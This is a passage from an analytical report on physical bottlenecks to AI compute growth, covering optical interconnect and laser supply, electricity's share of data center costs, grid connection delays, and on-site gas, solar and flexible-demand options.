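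For these reasons, Patel and colleagues expected cloud companies to adopt CPO slowly in cluster networks. They expected it to matter more in rack-scale networks, where copper is reaching its distance limit and pluggable optics would use too much power. An intermediate design, near-packaged optics, keeps the optical engine close to the chip but on a separate, detachable base. It saves less energy than CPO but is easier to repair.

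### Competing with AI chips for TSMC's factories

Broadcom's newest switch chip, Tomahawk 6, uses TSMC's N3 process, as do many of the latest accelerators. The newest DSPs also use 3-nanometer processes. These DSPs are much smaller than accelerators, but the 18,432-GPU cluster described above needs 2.5 per GPU.

Switches take a modest share of the wafers. A three-layer network of 128-port switches needs about one switch chip for every 26 GPUs. Each of these GPUs has two large dies, so if a switch chip were as big as one die, the network would add about 2% to the GPUs' silicon area. Rack-scale switches would add at most another 12.5%, since an NVL72 rack has 18 switch chips and 144 GPU dies. Moving wafers from switches to accelerators would therefore produce few extra accelerators and leave some accelerators without a network.

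CPO reduces demand for leading-edge wafers because it removes the DSPs and its optical engines use much older processes. But it increases demand for packaging. The package for Nvidia's Spectrum-X switch is 110 millimeters on each side, more than twice the area of a Blackwell package, and its assembly includes TSMC's CoWoS process. *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, from Telecompaper, reports that the research firm TrendForce sees advanced packaging as a possible limit on CPO, along with the yield of optical engines and capacity for making their silicon parts. CPO switches could compete with accelerators for packaging capacity, which was already very tight by July 2026.

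### The shortage of lasers

Silicon can guide and modulate light but can't produce it efficiently, so optical links need lasers made from other materials, which for most high-speed links means indium phosphide. *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈* (许) reports that most manufacturers still use indium phosphide wafers 2–4 inches across, while silicon fabs use 12-inch wafers with at least nine times the area. The industry is moving to 4- and 6-inch wafers, according to *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset* (Han, 2026). A 6-inch wafer has more than twice the area of a 4-inch one.

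The supply of indium phosphide itself is also at risk. China has restricted exports of it since February 2025, and *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) reports delayed export licenses, shortages and soaring prices. Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's capacity for making indium phosphide devices, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of them in 2026.

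Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, warned in July that the shortage of optical components would become worse than the memory shortage. The company was then shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted. In October he told Bloomberg that Lumentum had sold out until early 2029. 张's *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%* reports that the company's supply falls short of demand by about 70% for some products through 2027, and by 30% for others until 2028.

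Hurlston has an interest in making demand sound strong, and his customers, like TSMC's, may be overstating their needs. Binding contracts are better evidence of demand. Statementdog's transcript of Lumentum's August earnings call, *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, describes three-year contracts for pump lasers, which amplify light in long fibers. Most require the customer to pay even if it doesn't take the lasers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports that one new order for co-packaged and near-packaged optics came with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments. In late November, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained.

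Hurlston says new capacity takes three to five years to build, about as long as a leading-edge fab takes. Existing sites can grow faster. Lumentum raised capacity at its main plant near Tokyo 12-fold in two years and plans to invest at least $350 million more there and next door. It has also expanded a plant in Britain. Hurlston also says large cloud companies are willing to help pay for new capacity.

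Lumentum's revenue in the quarter reported in November was 2.4 times its level a year earlier. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the company's sales have almost kept pace. But revenue overstates the growth in bandwidth if prices have risen, and clusters that add switching layers need optical capacity to grow faster than computing power. Optical supply is probably growing almost fast enough to connect new chips, but too slowly to clear the backlog.

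Demand for optical links will jump when rack-scale networks move from copper to optics. Each Blackwell GPU in a three-layer cluster network now needs the equivalent of six 800-gigabit optical ports, and the rack-scale network would add 18. If all 24 used co-packaged optics and Nvidia's claim of 75% fewer lasers held for each of them, the number of lasers per GPU would stay about the same. But they would have to be high-power lasers, which are harder to make.

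鲍 reports in *Lumentum电话会* that Lumentum expects demand for its most powerful CPO lasers to start rising in the second half of 2027, and its leading customer to deploy them at scale in 2028. New plants started in late 2026 wouldn't be ready before late 2029. Until then, the extra lasers will have to come from expanding existing sites, using larger wafers and improving yields.

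## Does more AI compute require cheaper electricity?

Chips and lasers are scarce because their factories take years to expand. A common worry about electricity is its cost, which can mean three things. The first is the price per kilowatt-hour, which determines a site's electricity bill. The second is the energy used per computation, which determines how much work the site can do with the power it has. The third is what the owner loses while waiting for the site to get power. These can vary separately. For example, a place with cheap electricity may have a five-year queue for a grid connection.

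### Electricity's share of the bill

Epoch AI modeled the yearly cost of a typical US data center in 2026. In the model, a large cloud company owns the site, which takes all its power from the grid. The site has 1 gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment, is filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, and costs about $8.5 billion a year.

On average the equipment draws 71% of its capacity. The PUE is 1.14, well below the full-load figure of 1.4 from Epoch AI's power breakdown. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices that gives more weight to states with more data center projects. The yearly electricity bill is therefore:

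1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Electricity accounts for 7% of the site's total costs. Halving its price would cut those costs by 3.5%, and doubling it would add 7%. The price would have to rise about eightfold, to 68 cents, to raise those costs by 50%.

Most of the other 93% is the cost of capital goods, mainly servers. To compare a one-time purchase with a yearly bill, Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor:

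CRF = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

Here *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors expect. The result is like the yearly payment on a loan with equal installments. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks, so $1 billion of servers counts as $240 million a year. A five-year life and a discount rate of about 6.4% would give that factor. On those assumptions, $200 million of the yearly cost is the price divided by five, and the other $40 million is the investors' return. Buildings last longer, so their factor is only 0.13.

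The total depends heavily on how long the chips last. If computing equipment lasts three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year, of which electricity is 4.5%. If it lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 billion, of which electricity is 8.4%. The $6 billion difference is ten times the electricity bill, so an owner has more to gain from keeping chips useful for longer than from cheap power. It is unclear which lifespan to assume. Epoch AI found that developers published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, but older chips can do other work for longer.

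At a site that already uses all the power it can get, energy efficiency has a much larger effect than the price of electricity. A 40% cut in the price of electricity would lower the model site's total cost by less than 3%. If new chips did 40% more computing per watt, the same power supply could support 40% more computing, provided the owner could get the chips.

### What waiting costs

An owner whose B200s sit idle for lack of power should be willing to pay almost any realistic price for electricity to run them. Renting a B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, or 2.5 with its share of the rest of the data center, so each kilowatt-hour brings in about $3.80 of rent. That is some 45 times what the electricity costs at the price in Epoch AI's model.

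*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats "speed-to-power" as the central principle in data center development. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) tried to quantify this by modeling the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries.

Lifetime value means 12 years of after-tax cash flow plus an estimate of the business's value at the end, discounted at 6% a year after inflation. The owner pays from its own cash, fills the site with GB200 racks and replaces the chips every four years. Each GPU initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, and rents fall as newer chips come out. The results average the case where the owner waits for a grid connection and the case where it runs small gas generators until the connection is ready.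 The US site is worth roughly $10 billion.

| Change to the US site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
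| Natural gas costs twice as much | $20 million |

The last two rows apply only to the case with on-site generation. They suggest that an owner could pay twice as much for turbines and still be better off if this got the site running about four months sooner.

The electricity figure is about what Epoch AI's model would predict. Electricity for a 100-megawatt version of that site would cost $59 million a year, or about $500 million before tax over 12 years, discounted at 6%.

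A year's delay reduces the project's value by only $543 million, even though Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the site to earn nearly $200 million a month at first. The loss is small because the delay postpones the spending as well as the revenue. Moving both back by a year at a 6% discount rate reduces the project's value by 5.7%, which accounts for the whole loss. In this model, the owner hasn't yet bought the chips when the delay happens. If the chips have already arrived, they lose value while they sit idle, and the owner forgoes rent it can't fully recover later. The model also leaves out any lead that an AI developer might lose to its competitors. For a developer that already has the chips, $543 million is probably a large underestimate.

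The figures for delays of less than a year are less reliable because the model discounts by whole years. A delay of a few months can push a multibillion-dollar chip purchase into the next year and distort the result. A delay of exactly one year should avoid most of this problem.

A year's delay costs the site more than doubled electricity prices would, but this depends on rents. The delay costs a fixed share of the site's value, while the extra electricity costs about the same amount however much the site earns. The two losses would be equal if the site were worth 19% less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. At that ratio, revenue would have to fall by only about 11% for the losses to be equal.

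Rents in late November 2026 were close to the $10 assumption, at $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. But one of these prices rose and the other fell by about 5% in a single week, and quoted prices can be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in October, so the $2.74 that customers paid was 22% lower. A similar discount on Blackwell chips would make doubled electricity prices the costlier of the two.

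At rents close to today's, a US owner who can open a year sooner by paying 50% more for electricity should do so, because that adds only $221 million to its costs. The model supports this conclusion better than it supports the exact ranking.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that electricity prices aren't what attracts developers. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that the total cost of a 100-megawatt site would be about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, even though energy is cheaper in the United States. That comparison leaves out the time needed to connect large sites to the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include time and rank the UAE first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, largely because projects there move faster. Their ranking doesn't account for the 2026 war, which could erase the lead.

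### The case that energy must get cheaper

Electricity could become a problem later even if it is only 7% of the cost of computing today. Chips have been getting cheaper per computation, and if the energy they use per computation doesn't fall as quickly, electricity will become a larger share of the cost.

Epoch AI quantified this argument in 2024, assuming that computation per dollar of chips doubles every two years and computation per watt doubles every three. After six years, a dollar buys 8 times as much computing, and each unit of computing needs a quarter of the power, so a dollar's worth of chips draws twice as much power as before. If the price of electricity stays the same, the cost of powering the chips also doubles relative to the cost of buying them.

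Power from gas plants with carbon capture would cost about 20% as much as the GPUs it supplies, rising to 40% by 2030. The 20% estimate assumes an H100 that costs $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the data center's power use. Building the plants would cost up to about $4,000 per GPU, and running them for a long training run would add about $2,000.

If the trend continued, power would cost 80% as much as chips by 2036 and more than chips by the late 2030s. From then on, the cost of computing would depend mainly on power, and cheaper chips would do little to reduce it. It could not fall much faster than energy use per computation unless electricity became cheaper.

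Building costs also depend on power use, because cooling and electrical equipment have to grow with it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that 20–30% of a data center's construction and equipment budget goes to things other than computing equipment. Counting these along with electricity, roughly a fifth of yearly costs depend on power. Cheaper electricity wouldn't reduce the cost of buildings, though, so this is mostly an argument for more efficient chips.

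Falling chip prices would also raise electricity's share of the cost. Nvidia's high margins on its chips make electricity look cheap by comparison. Suppose that servers and networks make up 80% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model and that their price halves. The total falls to $5.1 billion, and electricity's share rises from 7% to 12%.

Still, the 2024 figures don't show that growth in AI compute requires cheaper electricity. Epoch AI itself concluded that even very large power supplies would be affordable compared with the chips if builders could add capacity at about the current cost. If power rises from 20% to 40% of GPU cost, a dollar spent on chips and power together buys 6.9 times as much computing after six years, compared with 8 times for a dollar spent on chips alone. Computing per dollar then grows 38% a year instead of 41%.

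The 20% estimate is also high. It counts the full cost of a power plant, which can run for decades, against a single generation of chips, and it includes carbon capture, which no one had deployed at scale on gas plants. Without carbon capture, construction would cost about $1,500 per GPU, and the total would be at most 12% of the GPU's price.

### Has the power needed per dollar of chips risen?

The projection depends on the gap between two growth rates, and small changes in either make a large difference over six years.

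Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. That is faster than the 41% a year implied by doubling every two years, though the 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then computing power per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. This period is a weak basis for a trend because it covers just one change of chip generation. Since the early 2010s, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is growth of 32% a year.

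Estimates of energy efficiency vary too. The 2024 projection assumed that computation per watt would grow 28% a year, which Epoch AI rounded to a doubling every three years. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the rate for leading chips at 40% a year, a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of AI chips repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies growth of only 29% a year. According to the same overview, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year.

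| Computation per dollar | Computation per watt | Power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips after six years |
|---|---|---|
| +41% a year (2024 projection) | +26% a year (2024 projection) | 2.0 times as much |
| +49% (since 2023) | +29% | 2.3 times |
| +49% (since 2023) | +40% | 1.5 times |
| +32% (since the early 2010s) | +29% | 1.1 times |
| +32% (since the early 2010s) | +40% | 0.7 times |

Epoch AI judges in its November 2026 overview that the two trends roughly cancel out, so the watts used per dollar of chips have stayed about flat. The table shows that this is plausible but far from certain. The rates in the table also cover different groups of chips, since the 49% is for all chips sold in a quarter and the 40% is for the leading models only.

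Comparing two actual chips avoids some of these problems. Nvidia's P100 sold for $5,700 in 2016. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, or roughly $42,000 in 2025 dollars. In the 200,000-GPU cluster that SemiAnalysis modeled, the computing equipment for each GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, or 2.5 to 3 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads. Buyers therefore spend $14,000–17,000 on GB300s for each kilowatt they need. For the H100, they spent about $17,600 per kilowatt at its 2023 price and $15,300 at its 2025 price.

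The ranges overlap, so the trend could be flat. But if the low end of the GB300 range is right, power per dollar has risen by about 26% since 2023, close to the pace of the 2024 projection. Even if power per dollar doubled over six years, electricity would rise only from 7% to about 13% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

Peak computing power may also understate the energy savings in inference. The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown much faster than its 8-bit computing power, so the electricity needed for each useful answer has probably fallen faster than computation per watt has risen.

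Total electricity use can still rise. If each year's new chips have 2.5 times the total computing power of the previous year's and do 40% more computation per watt, they need about 1.8 times as much power. Owners can pay for that electricity if spending on chips grows at a similar rate, but someone still has to build the power plants to supply it.

### Who is sensitive to the price

Electricity prices matter most to companies with thin margins. At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' starting rents, a 1-gigawatt site would take in nearly $24 billion a year, and doubling the electricity price would cut its surplus over Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs by about 4%. If a site earned only 10% more than its costs, the same increase would cut its surplus by about 70%. Companies that sell access to open models could easily end up with margins this thin, because any competitor can run the same model.

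Even so, electricity is a tiny expense for an ordinary chatbot. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Someone who sent 20 such messages a day would use about 37 cents' worth of electricity in a year. Agents use much more electricity because their inputs and outputs are longer.

Older chips are more exposed to electricity prices because their rents fall while their power use stays the same. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 14 cents an hour for an H100 and 21 cents for a B200. That is 5% of the H100's rent in October and 2% of the B200's in November. If the H100's rent fell to 50 cents an hour, electricity would be 28% of it. By then the owner has usually paid for the chip, and will keep running it only if the rent covers electricity and other running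 costs. Expensive electricity therefore makes owners retire chips sooner, which reduces the stock of compute even if they keep buying new chips at the same rate.

Companies that pay less for chips spend a larger share of their money on power. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much. This is partly because Epoch AI prices these chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin. If two chips use the same amount of power and one costs a third as much as the other, the cheaper chip's electricity cost is three times as large relative to its price.

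Large differences in electricity prices between countries can matter as much as delays in opening a site. Industrial electricity in the United Kingdom costs about three times as much as in the United States. Tripling the price in Epoch AI's model raises the site's total cost by 14% and electricity's share of that cost to 18%. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, doubling the price costs a US site $441 million. Tripling it to the British level is twice as large an increase and would cost about $880 million, the same as opening 18 months late. All else equal, a British site would be worth less than an American one even if it opened a year sooner.

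In China, the energy used per computation is the larger problem. The newsletter writer ruima argues that Chinese developers have enough electricity but that less efficient domestic chips raise the cost of each token. If a chip uses twice as much electricity for the same work, the price of electricity must be half as high for the energy cost to stay the same. Low prices are therefore worth more to a Chinese operator than to an American one with Nvidia's latest chips.

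Electricity prices could also rise in the United States as AI's demand grows. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, while other observers blame flawed demand forecasts by the regional grid operator. If the full price a data center pays for electricity rose by 76%, the total cost of Epoch AI's model site would rise by about 5%. At November's rents, a new 1-gigawatt site would earn that back in about a week.

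## How fast can data centers get power?

Most data center owners can afford electricity, but they may have to wait years for a grid connection. A project's time to power is the time from its approval until it has electricity and is running chips. Some utilities have told developers that power promised for 2027 won't arrive until 2029.

### From request to running load

A data center developer first asks the local utility or regional grid operator for a connection. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. If the data center would overload a line or a transformer, the utility has to design upgrades, estimate their cost and build them. If the region is also short of generating capacity, someone has to build a power plant, which needs its own grid study and connection.

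Connection waits are better documented for power plants than for data centers. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median wait for a US plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had taken a median of 34 months to reach that stage.

Speculative requests cause much of the delay. A developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project, then build wherever it gets power first, so connection queues greatly overstate demand. Texas had 143.5 gigawatts of data centers waiting to connect in October 2025, although demand on its main grid has never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that one utility, AEP Ohio, had 35 gigawatts of requests in mid-2024, and that 68% of them had no secured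 land. Serious projects have to wait in the same queues, and when a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

The table combines these figures with wait times for equipment from *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). The figure for lines and substations comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, as reported in *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

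| Step | Recent wait | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study and connection agreement | 34 months | Median for US power plants, 2023 |
| New gas power plant | At least 4 years | United States; 4–6 years for the most efficient type |
| Transmission line or substation | Roughly 4–6 years | Worldwide; about twice the time needed for a data center |
| Large transformers | 3–4 years | Units that connect US power plants; about 18 months was normal |
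| High-voltage switchgear | No single figure | With transformers, a cause of slips from 2027 to 2029 |

Some of these steps overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the individual waits. A site beside a substation with spare capacity can skip several steps. The slowest step a site needs determines when it can open, so buying transformers early won't help it open sooner if the transmission line is finished later.

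Projects move faster in the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese developers depend less on scarce gas turbines. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports IEA projections that coal will supply nearly half the power for China's AI data centers, while gas will supply about 60% for large US ones. Planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 article on the IEA's projections.

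### The case that power is a severe limit

In March 2025 CSIS described electricity as the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tested a similar idea in June 2026 by estimating how much new demand each part of the US grid could accept:

spare capacity = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited supply is the amount that planners count on power plants to deliver when the grid is under the most strain. It is much lower than the plants' maximum output. Solar gets little credit because the panels all produce power during about the same hours, and shortages increasingly come after sunset. Batteries that can discharge for four hours help at first, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from shortages longer than four hours.

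By this measure, spare US capacity was close to zero in June 2026 and will turn negative by 2027. The country adds only about 15 gigawatts of accredited supply a year, which factories and other users also need. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 gigawatts of new data centers in 2026, rising to 84 gigawatts a year by 2030. They expect new gas plants to add less than 10 gigawatts a year until 2028.

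PJM, the largest US grid operator, is already short of capacity. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134.5 gigawatts, 6.5 gigawatts less than it needed. That leaves a reserve margin of 14.4%, below its target of 20%. PJM should still have enough electricity on an ordinary day, but extreme weather or several plant failures at once would be more dangerous.

Faster studies alone wouldn't fix this. About 57 gigawatts of power projects in PJM have cleared their studies and have signed an agreement or been offered one. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that had signed agreements, mostly because of permits, equipment delays or financing.

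The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, describes a similar problem worldwide. Its main projection is that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Just 93 large AI sites account for about 50 gigawatts of planned capacity, close to Great Britain's peak demand (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). In some major markets, the announced data centers would need more power than the entire local system now supplies at its peak.

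The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030, even though turbines and transformers have become harder to get. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, half the 50% growth that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports for these centers in 2025.

Local opposition can stop a project that has solved its technical problems. Some places have imposed moratoria on new data centers, and Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46* lists a Heatmap report on lawsuits challenging them as unconstitutional. Higher bills are one likely source of opposition. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, and consumers bear much of that cost. A local moratorium mainly pushes developers to other places, where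 they may have to start again with a new site and a new connection request, but it doesn't reduce the country's power supply.

### Paying to avoid the wait

Epoch AI made the opposing case in its December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* It argued that AI companies can pay for power sources that other buyers would find too expensive, such as gas turbines and solar panels with batteries, because electricity is a small part of their costs. They can also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

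The gas turbines that developers often install cost $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, which is 10–14% of the price of the GB300 chips that a kilowatt can run. Fuel cells cost about twice as much as turbines.

With on-site generation, the power plant stands at the data center and can run wholly or partly independently of the grid. Pandey and colleagues compare the main types, using prices and lead times from late 2025:

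| Equipment | Size of one unit | Installed cost per kW | Delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Usually quick |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger engines |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Varies | Weeks |
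| Large combined-cycle plant | Up to a gigawatt or more | Varies | Orders booked into 2028–29 | About 2 years |

Combined-cycle plants use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. They get much more electricity from the same fuel than a gas turbine alone, but they are slow to build. So some developers start with small turbines or engines and keep them as backup once the combined-cycle plant is running.

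On-site power usually costs more than grid power because the owner has to provide its own spare capacity. The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, so it is out for about six hours a year. To supply a 200-megawatt site reliably, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 megawatts each (43% more capacity than the site uses) or nine turbines of 30 megawatts each (35% more). AI companies can reduce this cost by accepting more interruptions. Many of Meta's newer AI data centers have no backup generators, and Meta aims for only 99% uptime at them, which allows up to 3.7 days a year without power.

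By a rough estimate, power from on-site gas turbines might cost a little under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.34 cents for grid power in Epoch AI's cost model. This assumes that turbines cost $1,850 per kilowatt, the owner buys 35% more capacity than the site's peak load, the site uses 70% of its peak load on average, and investors expect an 8% return. Spread over 15 years, the turbines cost about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million BTU (a standard unit of heat) adds about 3.8 cents, and maintenance perhaps another cent.

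If the owner uses the turbines for only five years and can't resell them, the total rises to about 15 cents. That is 80% more than grid power, but it would add only about 6% to the overall cost of Epoch AI's model site. A higher gas price would increase the extra cost, and a decent resale price would reduce it.

### Can turbine makers keep up?

The most serious backlog is for large turbines. By late 2025, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. The IEA found that orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business's *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

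Like TSMC, these manufacturers have been cautious about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, just before demand collapsed, and had another slump from 2017 to 2022. GE Vernova now plans to make 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 level. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 gigawatts a year to more than 30 by 2028–30. Both also need turbine blades that withstand extreme heat. Four companies make most of the West's supply, and they also sell to jet engine makers.

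Smaller equipment has been easier to get. By the end of 2025, 12 suppliers each had more than 400 megawatts of orders from US data centers, including Wärtsilä, which built its business on ship engines. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, planned to be able to make 2 gigawatts of them a year by the end of 2026. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that developers had overcome the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared, and that more turbines were appearing on the secondary market.

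They expect the market for on-site generation at US data centers to pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029, which looks much harder to meet. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make about 54 gigawatts of turbines a year, and those have to serve utilities and other customers around the world. Engines, fuel cells and refurbished turbines would therefore have to supply a large part of the 50 gigawatts. The IEA estimates a total of only 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity for data centers worldwide.

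### xAI's Memphis site

xAI's first Colossus data center is the best-known example of what on-site generation can do. When it opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, more than 50 times as much.

The company avoided the order backlog by renting 16-megawatt turbines small enough to travel by truck, along with 34 truck-mounted engine systems. Tesla batteries helped smooth sudden changes in the chips' power use, which can disrupt a small power plant. The company planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines, and to keep the generators for emergencies.

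Gas turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, accused xAI in June 2025 of running turbines in Memphis without the required air permits. xAI had relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The county's health department approved permits for 15 turbines the following month.

Permits can take longer than installing the equipment. Pandey and colleagues found that an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, and that permitting delayed one of the large sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI's Stargate project. xAI chose a location near the Tennessee-Mississippi border for its next site. Tennessee couldn't issue permits in time, so the company built a gigawatt-scale power plant on the Mississippi side. Fuel cells avoid much of this problem because they don't burn the gas, though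 they still release carbon dioxide.

### Solar, batteries and flexible demand

Solar panels and batteries don't need turbines or air permits, and factories can produce them in large numbers. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*, Jigar Shah, a former US Energy Department official, called solar and batteries the only way to meet the country's goals. Neil Chatterjee, a former federal energy regulator, agreed but thought some gas would be necessary too.

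Running a data center on solar alone takes a lot of panels and batteries. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, a site that constantly uses 100 megawatts needs at least 400 megawatts of panels. It would also need about 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours with little sun, much longer than the two to four hours that batteries on the grid typically run. Cloudy weather would require even more storage, but adding gas generators for long cloudy periods would make the system much smaller.

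Grids have enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A new data center with flexible demand could use this idle capacity by drawing less power during those few hours.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, published in February 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the US grid could take if that load could be cut when demand peaks. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand. In each area they added a constant new load and cut it whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's past seasonal peak. With cuts equal to 0.25% of the electricity the new load would otherwise use in a year, the 22 areas could take a total of 76 gigawatts.

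That 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but the cuts would usually be partial, spread over about 85 hours a year and each lasting less than two hours on average. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new load would keep at least half its power. A data center could manage this by delaying some work, drawing on batteries or running its backup generators.

The estimate of 76 gigawatts is best treated as an upper limit. It assumes that power plants can meet demand up to the past peak at any time of year, although some close for maintenance in the milder seasons. It also leaves out transmission limits, so an area might have enough power but be unable to deliver it to a particular site. If every new US data center were flexible, the construction that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect would use up all 76 gigawatts during 2028.

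Few data centers have such agreements so far, partly because utilities and regulators have been slow to offer them. Texas approved two kinds in June 2026. The first lets a flexible site connect at its full size if the grid operator can reduce its demand when lines are overloaded. A 150-megawatt site might have to drop to 100 megawatts. The second permanently limits how much a site with its own power plant can take from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt site might draw no more than 100 megawatts and generate the rest. Utilities elsewhere increasingly require large data center companies to bring their own power or supply contracts before connecting, according to the University of Houston's *Growing the US electricity system*.

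### What each side measures

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' figures and Epoch AI's argument can both be right, because the figures cover how much reliable power the grid can provide, while the argument is about whether AI companies can get power from any source. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still forecast record data center construction, because they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US sites from 2028. In *Navigating US data center energy demand*, written for S&P Global, Levitt and Giuffre similarly expect data centers to outgrow the grid but still get power. They expect the highest prices to go to sources that are quick to build or that help where and when power is most constrained.

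National power totals are a poor guide to whether a particular site will open on time. A company whose chips arrive in early 2027 can't power them that year with a turbine due in 2028. It can use spare power in another state only if it can move the chips or spread its work over several sites.

The size of the national shortage also depends on how many data centers companies build. If annual construction grows at a steady rate from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, the United States will add about 240 gigawatts over those five years. O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects only 120 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide by the end of the decade. If three quarters of that were in the United States, the country would add about 18 gigawatts a year. Grid growth of 15–20 gigawatts could then cover much of the increase, even after other users took their share.

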